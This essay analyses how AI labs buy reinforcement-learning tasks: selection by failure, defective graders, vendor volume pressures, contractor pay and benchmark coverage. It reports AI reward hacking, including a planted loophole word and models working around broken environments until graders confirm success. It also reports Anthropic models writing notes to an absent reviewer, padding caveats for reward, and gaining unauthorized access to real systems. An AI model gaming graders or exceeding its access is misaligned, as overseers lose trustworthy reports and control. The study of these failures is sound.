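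Like Scale AI, Huzzle Labs uses failure as a selling point. It advertises its environments for coding, computer use and office work as "hard enough that today's best models fail most tasks". It reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 31.4% and GPT 5.5 scores 27.2% on its sample coding tasks, and that they score 19.6% and 15.3% on its office tasks. Huzzle labels these numbers "Pass@8 mean", but it also describes them as graded rewards over eight trials, so they are probably average scores with partial credit. The difference matters to a buyer because a standard pass@8 of 31.4% on equally hard tasks would mean the model passes only about 4.6% of single attempts.

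### Broken tasks look hard

A task that omits necessary information, or whose grader rejects correct answers, has a low pass rate regardless of the model's skill. Choosing tasks because models fail them therefore increases the share of such tasks. In a hypothetical example, a vendor drafts 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are defective, and the lab accepts only tasks below a certain pass rate. Half of the defective tasks fall below it, while the other half have graders so lax that models pass easily. Of the 900 sound tasks, 10% are hard enough to be accepted. The lab therefore accepts 50 defective tasks and 90 sound ones, so the defective share rises from 10% of the drafts to 36% of the accepted tasks.

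Then the lab trains a better model, and only 2% of the sound tasks are still hard enough. The lab now accepts only 68 of 1,000 drafts, down from 140. Of those 68, 50 are defective and 18 are sound, so 74% of what the lab buys is defective, even though the vendor's writers are as careful as before.

The defective share rises to 74% only if the better model has as much trouble with the defective tasks as the old one did. If the number of defective tasks in the accepted range fell by the same factor as the number of sound ones, the share would stay at 36%. The pessimistic assumption seems closer to the truth when a grader requires something the instruction never mentions, since skill is little help in guessing it.

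SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 coding tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests grade the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, even though three experts had screened every task before the benchmark came out.

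In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests would pass only if the model had created a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

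OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, so its figures can't show that flaws were rarer among them. Even if none of them were flawed, about 16% of the benchmark's tasks would be.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the benchmark broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

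In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that OpenAI's audit couldn't, using SWE-Gym, a public collection of coding tasks for training. Two language models looked for tests that might reject a correct solution. When either flagged one, an AI agent wrote an alternative solution that followed the task description and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a solution that the model judged reasonable.

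Of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% were flawed in this way, compared with 20% of those it solved at least once but not every time. (The 74% matches the invented figure above only by coincidence.) These verdicts rely partly on the language models' judgment, but human labels from an earlier study of the same collection show a similar gap, 61% against 21%. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), using a different collection and model, also reports far more low-quality tasks among those the model never solved.

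These public collections are only a stand-in for purchased tasks. Software developers wrote most of their tests to check one particular change to their own code, without expecting strangers to solve the same problem another way. A vendor that writes the instruction and the grader together can avoid that mismatch, but it may introduce others that outsiders can't find. Reflection describes the tasks it bought from vendors as high-quality and difficult but expensive, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the public audits. It doesn't say what share of those tasks it rejected.

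### Checks that remove defective tasks

A simple check is to run a reference solution, which should pass, and then an empty one, which should fail. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, describes such checks on open collections of coding tasks in *Scaling Agentic RL*. It kept 17,202 of 20,181 tasks in one collection and only 2,232 of 4,703 in another. These checks catch broken software and tasks that a model can pass without doing anything. They can't catch a grader that rejects other correct solutions, because the reference solution always fits its own tests.

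Labs can remove more defective tasks by requiring at least one success from a model, and still more by adding a blind solve, in which a person attempts the task without seeing the answer. The table continues the invented example, assuming that a required success removes half of the defective tasks the lab would otherwise accept, that a blind solve removes four-fifths of those left, and that neither check removes any sound tasks.

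| Checks before acceptance | Defective share, first model | Defective share, better model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate only | 36% | 74% |
| At least one success as well | 22% | 58% |
| A blind human solve as well | 5% | 22% |

A pass shows only that the grader accepted the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly call for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that such a parameter might have been added around a certain release of the software, which suggests that it remembered the project's history. On SWE-Bench Pro, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 72.6 points of the 80.3%, so models must also have passed some broken ones.

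A blind solve is better at exposing missing information, because the solver has to guess it too. But a solver who works for the same vendor as the task's writer may share the writer's habits and guess right. A blind solve also won't expose a grader that accepts wrong answers, because that grader will accept the solver's correct answer too. Blind solves are also expensive. At the $150 an hour in Foody's illustration, an eight-hour solve costs $1,200, more than many tasks sell for.

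Reflection applies a version of the required-success rule to its command-line terminal tasks, discarding any that a strong model can't solve within a set number of attempts. It acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is impossible. Chakma and colleagues confirm that such a rule discards some solvable tasks. Of 218 problems that earned no reward in at least one of their training runs, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

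For training, defective tasks that the model sometimes passes are a larger concern than those it always fails, which waste compute but barely change the model. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, dropping the tasks that the model never solved would have removed 40% of the flawed tasks, but only 4% of the mixed groups that flawed tasks produced. Nearly all of the flawed feedback came from tasks that the model sometimes passed, and a filter that requires at least one success keeps those tasks. One of them was to add a warning to a program. The description gave no wording, but the tests accepted only the exact sentence that the original developers had used, so training favored the rollouts that happened to reproduce it.

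They then trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks and tested it on two benchmarks. Training on the audited set raised its average score by 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the original set. When they replaced the original set's never-solved tasks with easier ones, the gain was 0.9 points. The study covers one small model with three runs per set, and the results of the audited and original runs overlapped on each individual benchmark. Even so, the study gives labs little reason to think that filtering tasks by pass rate can replace inspecting the graders.

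### Difficulty and reward hacking

Graders that are too lax also do more harm on hard tasks. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts (another invented number), about one pass in a hundred is false on a task the model really solves half the time, but about a third are false on a task it really solves only 2% of the time. GRPO also gives rare successes more weight. A single pass in a group of 64 gets an advantage of about +7.9, compared with +1 for each pass when half the group succeeds, so if that single pass is a trick, training strongly reinforces it.

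However, a real grader's error rate isn't necessarily constant. Zhang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the distinct passing solutions to their audited tasks were wrong, and the errors weren't clearly concentrated in the hard tasks. When they added tests that caught a quarter of these errors, scores on the outside benchmarks did not change detectably. They caution that the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong solutions, so the scores might miss an improvement. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a similar comparison on short programming problems, where stricter tests improved the final result by only 0.2 points.

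An experiment with a deliberate loophole gives more direct evidence that difficulty affects hacking. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers asked a model with one billion parameters to write short texts that obeyed rules such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences". The model got a visible reward for following the rules and a hidden reward whenever its text contained an unrelated word, such as "silver", which the instructions never mentioned. The researchers changed how the model earned the visible reward and counted the training steps until the hidden reward reached half its maximum.

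| How the model earned the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps to half the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| By passing every check at once | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| By passing only the easiest check | At the maximum from the start | 47 |
| By passing any one check | At the maximum from the start | 51 |
| By its average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| By its average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

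The model found the loophole fastest when it couldn't solve the real task, and slowest when it could make steady progress. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two rewards compete for influence over each update, so the hidden one dominates when the visible one provides no learning signal. But the last two settings were both moderately difficult and still differed by 19 steps, so difficulty can't be the only factor. The loophole was also available on every attempt, unlike most flaws in a commercial grader. And a model can still learn from a task it passes 5% of the time, because a group of 64 attempts nearly always includes a real success.

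The same researchers found that rare tricks can spread too. In a story-writing version, the word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of the model's texts at first and in nearly 48% after 100 steps of training that rewarded it. A vendor that inspected ten rollouts before delivery would have had a 98% chance of not seeing the word.

### Cheap ways to make a task hard

Even a task with a reliable grader can be hard in ways that do users little good. A writer who needs a lower pass rate can design a problem that takes more reasoning, but that takes an expert a long time. The writer can lower the pass rate more quickly by deleting a helpful sentence, asking about an obscure fact or leaving an awkward button in the software. The lab can't tell from the pass rate which method the writer used.

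Tasks can be hard because their descriptions leave out necessary information. Zhang and colleagues added unstated requirements to flawed task descriptions without giving away the solutions. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the small model's passes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. Across all the repaired tasks, the average gain was 2.1 passes out of eight, while unchanged tasks showed no gain when retested.

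Missing information is a fault only if the agent can't recover it. Users leave things out too, and Reflection deliberately writes some vague instructions, omitting requirements that the agent can work out from the files, the context or common sense. If a manager asks for "the usual report" and last month's report is in the folder, finding it is part of the job. If the folder is empty and the grader accepts only one layout, the agent can pass only by guessing that layout.

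Obscure knowledge is harder to judge, since some jobs depend on it. A tax specialist is valuable partly because she knows rules that most accountants have never read. A lab could give the model the relevant fact and rerun the task. If the pass rate jumps, the model lacked knowledge rather than skill, and the lab can decide whether to use reinforcement learning to teach that knowledge. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes tasks built around this distinction between knowledge and skill, and screens each candidate task by running two fixed agent setups on it. It warns that the screen doesn't estimate how useful a task is for training.

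Software can make a task hard by accident. Reflection lists websites that the agent can't reach, overly strict time or memory limits, and faults in the isolated computers on which the agent works. Some of its programming problems had time limits suited to C++, a fast language, which could make them impossible to solve in Python. Agents also meet awkward software in real offices, but a clone may have different quirks from the product it imitates, so learning to work around a clone's broken menu may not help an agent use the real product.

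A buyer can use the specification to try to rule out tasks that are hard for superficial reasons. When Reflection generates university-level math questions, it requires the difficulty to come from the depth of reasoning, not from heavy notation or large numbers. A lab could put a similar rule in a contract, but somebody would have to read the tasks to enforce it.

### Common requests that usually succeed

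Selection by failure also leaves out tasks that models usually get right, and some of these may cause users more trouble than the hard ones. In an invented example, scheduling meetings makes up 40% of requests to an agent, and the agent fails 10% of the time. Reconciling accounts across three currencies makes up 0.5% of requests, and the agent fails 95% of the time. Out of 100,000 requests, scheduling causes 4,000 failures and reconciliation causes 475. A lab that accepted only tasks with pass rates below 7% would buy the reconciliation tasks and turn down the scheduling tasks.

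Users may still care more about the rare failures. In this example, the two problems would be equally serious if a failed reconciliation did about 8.4 times as much harm as a failed meeting request, which is easy to believe if the accounts go to an auditor. The pass rate reflects neither how often users make a request nor how much a failure harms them.

How the scheduling failures are distributed also matters. If the agent always fails on a certain tenth of the requests, perhaps those that span several time zones, a vendor could find those requests and sell them as hard tasks. But if the agent fails one time in ten on any scheduling request, for no consistent reason, every such task has a pass rate of 90% and none qualifies. A lab that buys by pass rate would buy no tasks that expose this second problem, though a user who has to check every calendar entry would notice it quickly.

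A lab using GRPO could still train on a task that its model passes 90% of the time. With groups of 64 rollouts, almost every group would contain both successes and failures, which gives the model something to learn from. Most of the rollouts would be successes, so the lab would use a lot of compute to get a few failures. Labs that exclude these tasks are deciding that the compute does more good elsewhere.

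There is some evidence that labs exclude easy tasks. Reflection removed software tasks that a reference model solved reliably, and math questions that its starting model could often answer with little thinking. Its model may still have practiced ordinary work, since labs also train models on written examples and other data. Practice on hard tasks may also improve performance on easy ones. Reflection's model improved from 50.1 to 57.9 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, during a stretch of training that included no search tasks. This is evidence of transfer between two kinds of hard task, but it doesn't show whether the model also became more dependable at simple requests.

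### The case for buying hard tasks

Labs buy tasks for models they haven't finished training, so a task that is too hard today may be the right difficulty in a few months. One person Barber and Denain interviewed described a useful batch as a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The model learns from the easier tasks first, and after some training it begins to pass tasks that were at 0%. A neolab researcher called this a "smooth gradient" and considered it very important.

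Reflection's experience fits this description. During training, the share of a set of competitive programming problems that its model reliably solved rose from about 10% to about 70%. Toward the end of the run, Reflection also switched to a harder set of software tasks. If it had bought only tasks its model could already partly do, it would have run out of useful material much sooner.

Models can be slow to improve on hard tasks. Chakma and colleagues reanalyzed a group of math problems that earlier researchers had called unlearnable. A small model did improve on them, but only about a third as fast as on the problems those researchers had classed as learnable.

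Keeping unsolved tasks in training is worthwhile only if the tasks are sound. During Zhang and colleagues' training runs, the model began to earn rewards on some of the audited tasks that it had never solved before, averaging 7.6% over the run. On the flawed tasks that it had never solved, the average stayed at 0.8%. A lab that keeps a mixture of difficulties can use this difference to find faults that it missed at delivery. If the model starts to solve most of the tasks that began at 0% but still fails a few, those few are the first to inspect.

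## What does paying for volume do to the tasks?

Inspecting a suspicious task takes hours that a vendor could spend writing another task. If a lab pays for each accepted task, the vendor earns nothing for those hours unless the lab would otherwise have rejected the task.

In a hypothetical example, a vendor's team can finish 25 tasks a week if it hurries or 15 if it works carefully. When it hurries, ten tasks are defective. The lab's checks catch five of them, so the lab accepts 20 tasks and pays $20,000 at $1,000 each. When the team works carefully, all its tasks are sound, but it earns only $15,000. The lab gets 15 sound tasks either way, but when the team hurries, the lab pays an extra $5,000 for five defective ones. Better checks alone wouldn't make care more profitable than hurrying, because a team that hurried would still earn $15,000 if the lab caught all ten defective tasks. Care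 would be more profitable only if rejections also carried a penalty, such as a smaller next order.

### Why speed pays

Labs have good reasons to want many tasks. A benchmark needs only a few dozen to a few hundred, but reinforcement learning uses up tasks quickly, and *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* argues that people can't write thousands more by hand for every field. Mercor estimates that leading labs have met only 2 to 5% of their need for data, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on data companies by the Chinese technology outlet Silicon Star. Mercor hopes to supply the rest, so the estimate is partly a sales pitch. Huzzle Labs advertises hundreds of tasks a week and thousands a month.

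Some buyers also have budgets to use up. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's trade in training data, quotes an unnamed purchasing manager who has long worked with leading labs. According to the manager, large companies approve big budgets for chips and data at the start of the year. Advanced chips are hard to get in China, but the companies still spend the data money, reasoning that buying more surely can't make the results worse. Extra tasks can make the results worse, however, if they reward cheating.

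Tasks can lose value even while a vendor is working on them, because models keep improving. ChinaTalk adds that as strong models spread, a lab can eventually use one to produce good examples, or even build the environment, instead of paying a vendor. Human expertise can lose value the same way. Carolina Perez Sands, a language consultant who worked with Mercor, said models learned so fast from corrections that she was hardly needed after a few weeks, according to World Journal's *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單 教授卻嘆：錢不好賺*, which relays American press reports.

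This loss of value makes testing expensive. Suppose five labs would each pay $100,000 for an environment today, and the price halves every six months. If the vendor spends two more months on testing, each sale brings in about $79,000, and the vendor loses about $103,000 in total. The testing would have to raise the price by 26% to make up for the delay, and by more to cover its own cost.

ChinaTalk says it costs a vendor almost nothing to sell a finished product again, which gives vendors a reason to sell to as many customers as possible before the value drops. The four- to fivefold premium for exclusive rights is about what a vendor could earn by selling the same product to four or five labs. Resale can also help pay for quality. Testing that costs $60,000 would take 60% of the revenue from one $100,000 sale, but 12% of the revenue from five. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor,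 told Silicon Star that some datasets go to several buyers under agreed terms, so that their orders together cover the experts' time, the software and the review.

Later buyers may also rely on the first buyer's judgment. ChinaTalk gives this as a reason Chinese labs have bought the same products as American labs. A vendor that satisfies a demanding first customer can therefore win others. But if that customer missed a fault, every later buyer trains its model on the faulty product too.

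Website clones can stay useful longer than the tasks sold with them. Labs reuse the clones for later models and, according to Kourabi and Patel, also feed records of earlier runs into other stages of training. But if a lab buys a clone only once, the vendor earns nothing extra for making it durable unless the lab pays for that up front.

To sell to the same lab again, a vendor has to produce new material. Huxiu gives the example of a lab that buys 100,000 items and reworks them into perhaps 300,000. The lab won't buy the originals again, so a vendor that has covered one branch of law has to move on to another. This can broaden a lab's collection, which may benefit users. But the vendor moves on when the lab stops buying, whether or not the tasks cover what people in that branch of law need. Speed also matters. Z Finance reports that Chinese labs' priorities sometimes change monthly, and that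 a vendor with a friend inside a lab can get a two-week head start on finding experts and preparing samples.

### What contractors get paid for

Some contractors, like the vendor, are paid for each accepted piece of work. Amanda Brown, an assistant professor of biology in Texas, took on such work last year and found that the jobs took far longer than expected, according to World Journal. Managers judged her work below standard without giving reasons, and on some projects contractors were paid only after a supervisor approved the result. Sommer Wall, a lawyer working for Mercor, described a three-day rush before a deadline during which she could rest only in short stretches on her sofa.

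Payment can also depend on the model's failure. circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a friend, R, who wrote math questions for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. If the model answered a question correctly and quickly, the platform classed it as too easy and R earned nothing for the time spent on it. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. If R spent half of each week reviewing and lost a quarter of the writing hours to questions that were too easy, R would average about $31 an hour.

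A writer on these terms takes all the risk of trying something new, so the safest plan is to repeat the kind of question that stumped the model last time. The lab can then end up with many questions that test the same weakness. R's work also shows that volume pay and selection by failure can reinforce each other, because a writer who must produce hard questions quickly has more reason to use quick ways of making them hard, such as asking about obscure facts.

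Victoria, the communications expert who lost her pay when a task ran over time, told Bianet that the workforce tripled around the time the client cut the limit, and that new tasks disappeared within seconds. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but got only three hours of work in her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about tasks with bugs, and some had put "No DMs!" on their profiles. On a project like this, a contractor who stops to report a fault may lose the next task to somebody else.

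The lab can create this pressure even if it employs none of the workers. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit, into at least 30 platforms that supply data work to large technology companies. SOMO's researchers said these companies can affect working conditions by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines. The investigation covers data work in general, much of which is far simpler and worse paid than building environments.

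Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for having AI do work that required human judgment. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, one document indicated that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and reviewers treated unusually fast work as a warning sign. Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors Cox interviewed, said that it forbids AI use and removes anyone it catches. Nobody in the coverage blames piece rates, so the case is more useful as a sign of how hard it is to supervise such a large workforce. These contractors also rated ChatGPT's answers, and people who build environments may work on better terms.

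### One former employee's account

In August 2026, after a layoff, a former vendor employee who posts on X as Utah teapot (@SkyeSharkie) described how volume targets affected environments. This is one unverified account, and the author declines to name the company. It produced training data for agents that operate a computer's screen and for agents that use tools through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside software.

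Utah teapot says the company rushed nearly all of its environments and "vibecoded" them, meaning it let an AI write the software with little checking. The environments didn't match the products they imitated. The company discouraged bug reports, had staff build scenarios around the parts that worked, and encouraged the models that generated example runs to work around the faults until the grader confirmed success.

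In Utah teapot's view, the company was encouraging both people and models to reward hack. That term fits an agent that passes because the grader never checks the broken part of the environment, but not one that finds a way around a broken menu and still completes the order.

Even honest workarounds for broken functions can make a batch of tasks less representative. If search, notes and status changes work in a clone of a customer service program, but refunds and merging two accounts don't, the agent will never practice a refund there, however often customers ask for one. Complicated functions are probably more likely to break, since they change more records at once. A task writer left with the simple functions still needs a low pass rate, and an easy way to get one is to chain many simple steps together.

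According to the account, the company also disguised its software inconsistently, replacing some product names with invented ones but leaving others unchanged. A familiar name could therefore belong to the exercise or to a real service, so a model that strayed outside the environment had no reliable sign that it had done so.

Utah teapot believes that rushing for maximum volume is standard in the industry, and recalls similar pressure in an earlier job making synthetic 3D data, as far back as 2023, but two jobs are too few to establish an industry standard. Barber and Denain's interviews offer some independent support for a tension between volume and quality. Their interviewees described producing more environments and tasks without losing quality as a major challenge, and said the hard parts were coordinating a growing number of task builders and maintaining good quality checks. A vendor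 can fail at both without telling its staff to ignore bugs.

### Subcontracting and padded deliveries

Z Finance describes a more extreme case in China. A leading lab in Beijing ordered 100,000 question-and-answer items on law, medicine and programming for 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The main contractor passed the work to subcontractors at data centers in smaller cities. The subcontractors split it among campus agents and organizers of part-time work, who gave it to college students.

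| Who received the work | Payment per item | Share of the lab's price |
|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | 50 yuan | 100% |
| Regional subcontractor | 30 yuan | 60% |
| Campus agents and organizers | 12 to 15 yuan | 24 to 30% |
| Students | 1.5 to 3 yuan | 3 to 6% |

To earn 20 yuan an hour, a student would have to finish an item every four and a half to nine minutes. That leaves little time for a question that requires legal or medical reasoning.

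Z Finance adds that labs can usually check only 3 to 5% of a delivery, so contractors prepare the first 5% very carefully and fill in the rest with scripts.

The evidence for all this is secondhand. Z Finance credits the story of the order to Silicon Star and names neither the lab nor the contractors. Silicon Star's article on data companies also relies heavily on unnamed insiders, although it quotes a few people by name, including Mahapatra. The order may well be real, but nobody outside the lab and its contractors can check it or say how common such orders are.

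The account of the spot checks also holds only if the lab reads from the top of the file or its inspectors can't tell padding from real work. If 95% of a delivery were padding, three items chosen at random would all come from the careful part only once in 8,000 tries. A lab could sample at random, but recognizing padding is harder, especially when the inspector isn't a lawyer or a doctor.

The order was for questions and answers, and a vendor can't pad a delivery of agent tasks in quite the same way. A lab can run a model on every task and reject those that crash or fall outside the required range of difficulty. But a person has to read a task to judge whether anyone would ever ask for it, so a lab is more likely to do that for only a sample. A vendor could therefore fill a batch with tasks that pass the automatic checks but repeat a few scenarios under different names.

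The worker's tiny share of the price also doesn't seem typical of the whole industry. Mercor reportedly pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. A vendor that pays its experts well can still set quotas, but it has less need to choose people who will do an item in five minutes.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

The same problem can arise at a lab. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a review system that could not keep up with the company's supply of environments.

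Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack, and with that model it began building tools to monitor undesirable behavior in reinforcement learning. The tools grew from a few classifiers, models that sort text into categories, into an automated review of every environment before and during training. Anthropic still discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026, because the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer and to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments.

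By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than ever, and its systems could not vet them as quickly. A person had to decide on each environment that the automated review flagged, and reward hacks and misconfigurations appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries to avoid such training because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments, and found other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

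In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. One group rebuilt the software and wrote a specification that every environment and reward must meet. The employees responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before being used in another training run.

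During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated them only after repairs. This figure is a share of environments, so it doesn't measure how much of the tasks or training was affected. It may also be too low, because Anthropic says it fails to detect some flawed environments.

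Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a backlog could have that effect. Suppose a lab adds 1,000 environments a week, its monitors flag 15% of them, and its staff can examine 100. The queue grows by 50 a week and reaches 500 after ten weeks. The lab then has to delay training, hire more reviewers or accept quicker decisions, and hurried reviewers may well approve doubtful environments. Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

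The post does not say which environments Anthropic bought, so the 10% figure can't be used as a defect rate for vendors. Anthropic writes that "we were producing" the environments and that their owners had built them, which suggests that employees made many of them. Those employees presumably don't earn a fee for each environment, yet environments were still produced faster than they could be reviewed. A lab's own demand for training material can therefore create pressure for volume without any vendor or piece rate, and moving the work in-house won't necessarily remove it. A long review queue would also help a careless vendor, because reviewers would be more likely to miss its faults.

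In an Anthropic experiment, training on environments that models could hack produced a model that would take harmful actions for a higher score. The company suspects that its imperfect quality control was one cause, though not the only one, of incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems.

### Will expensive computing make quality win?

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They contrasted a small number of hand-built tasks with a much larger number of cheap, program-generated tasks that had less variety and weaker reward signals.

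Their estimate starts with the length of a rollout, which is one attempt at a task. A typical rollout in SWE-bench Verified took about 20,000 tokens, and in their experience rollouts on the newest training tasks averaged about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed that lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens a year later. With 64 rollouts at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, each run would cost $480 and five runs would cost $2,400, the figures they used for their forecast.

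At the lengths of August 2025, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five uses, which is the basis for their claim that labs should already spend about $500 per task. They see data and computing as complements, so spending heavily on one and little on the other wastes most of the money.

Mechanize, where they work, sells such tasks and so benefits if labs accept this argument, as does Chakra Labs, which endorses it.

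The answer depends heavily on the price of tokens. Erdil and colleagues use the public price because a lab could sell the same computing power to customers. If the lab has spare capacity, or if customers wouldn't buy that much more, its real cost is lower. At $3 per million tokens, the lifetime cost falls from $2,400 to $480.

A high computing bill also doesn't justify every kind of check. If 10% of tasks are useless, a lab wastes an average of $240 of computing per task bought, even if it uses the bad ones in all five runs. If it drops them after one run, it wastes $48. Either amount would pay for some automatic checks, but not for an eight-hour blind solve at $1,200. The stronger reason to pay for such expensive checks is that some tasks can harm the model. A useless task teaches the model nothing, but Anthropic lost three days of training because its model had learned bad habits.

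The lab pays for the computing each task uses, so a wasteful task costs the vendor money only if the lab notices and pays the vendor less. In the opening example, the hurried team earns $20,000 a week whether each task later uses $480 or $2,400 of computing.

By the forecast's deadline in August 2026, labs were paying for expensive tasks but still buying in bulk. Most reported prices went no higher than about $2,000, the edge of the predicted range, and Foody spoke of orders of 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, the nearly one million tasks that Reflection kept would have cost about $2 billion, so most must have been far cheaper.

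Erdil and colleagues also expected labs to rely less on masses of low-paid contractors and more on full-time experts. Consistent with this, Handshake has hired about 800 experts full-time, according to Z Finance. But Mercor still pays 30,000 contractors at least $4 million a day, according to World Journal, which cites The New York Times. These contractors are hardly low-paid, since their advertised pay averages about $105 an hour.

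According to Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher cited by Z Finance, many small data startups still sell almost nothing but AI-generated data, which a person checks briefly if at all. Records of agents using browsers and computers cost these startups very little to produce. At the other end of the market, Huxiu reports that a record of a complete work process sells for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), and that Chinese labs have begun to calculate the return on what they buy.

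Anthropic's freeze, eight months after the forecast, only partly supports it. The company did put quality first, but only after it had more environments than its reviewers could handle. Its stated reasons are reward hacking, accidental training on the chain of thought and messy code. It does not mention the cost of computing.

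## How closely do agent tasks match the work people want done?

A task can have working software and a reliable grader and still be something nobody would ask an agent to do. A batch of tasks can also contain plenty of useful work in the wrong proportions. To judge how representative a batch is, a lab can separately measure which kinds of work the tasks cover, how often each kind occurs, and whether the conditions are realistic.

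Suppose 30% of the requests from a lab's users concern coding, 30% research and 40% office administration. The lab buys a batch of tasks that is 70% coding, 20% research and 10% administration. The batch includes every kind of work, so its coverage is perfect, but the proportions differ. To measure that difference, the lab can add the gaps between the two sets of shares (40, 10 and 30 points) and halve the total. The result, 40%, is the share of the batch the lab would have to replace to match its users' requests.

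Agent tasks can differ from real work in conditions such as messy data, missing context, interruptions and requests that change partway through. A lab can have people label samples of real requests and agent tasks for each condition, then compare how often it occurs in each sample. If half of the real requests omit a fact that the agent has to look up or ask about, but only one in twenty tasks does, the agent gets little practice at noticing missing information.

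### Comparing benchmarks with the labor market

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured coverage and frequency for 43 public benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They included benchmarks that require an agent to act step by step in an interactive environment and have at least some tasks that resemble real work. Examples include SWE-bench and WebShop, a simulated online store.

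They compared these tasks with O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in 1,016 occupations. The occupations fall into 23 job families, such as management and legal work. A second classification sorts work into 41 activities, such as getting information, regardless of the job. They took the number of workers and their median pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Classifying every task would have been expensive, and many benchmarks contain similar tasks, so the team drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added almost no new kinds of work. This left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 read each instruction alongside the classification and listed every kind of work the task involved. It found a valid job category for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid activity for 95.5%.

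People then checked a sample of these labels and agreed with about nine in ten. The size of the check is unclear, because the main text describes two people checking 90 tasks, while the appendix describes three graduate students and 20 tasks from each benchmark. Some disagreements were hard to avoid because a task could fit more than one category. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or as programming.

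The benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly in computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. That job family makes up 7.6% of US employment by the team's count. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks, although 88% of its work is digital. Architecture and engineering account for 0.7% and legal work for 0.3%, although about 70% of the work in each is digital.

Benchmarks also concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the activity matters to it. (The paper puts the total at under 5%, though these figures add up to 5.5%.) Benchmarks rarely involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

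Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the job classification. That equals 13 of the 23 job families, so the figure seems to count whole families, and a single legal task would be enough to count all legal work as covered. The number of tasks in a benchmark has little to do with how many families it covers. WebShop's 12,251 tasks cover two, while the 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval cover 11.

The frequency results should be read with more caution because the reported shares depend heavily on how many benchmarks researchers have published in each field. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 68% of all the tasks but supply only 14% of the sample. The shares also don't account for how much labs use each benchmark, so a neglected one can count as much as SWE-bench.

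The tasks that labs buy are also separate from public benchmarks. A lab could test its models mostly on public coding problems while buying thousands of private legal tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks shape what developers train on, and Mercor's practice of working backwards from a customer's leaderboard target supports that claim. But Wang and colleagues didn't examine any purchases, so their study can't show how skewed a vendor's deliveries are.

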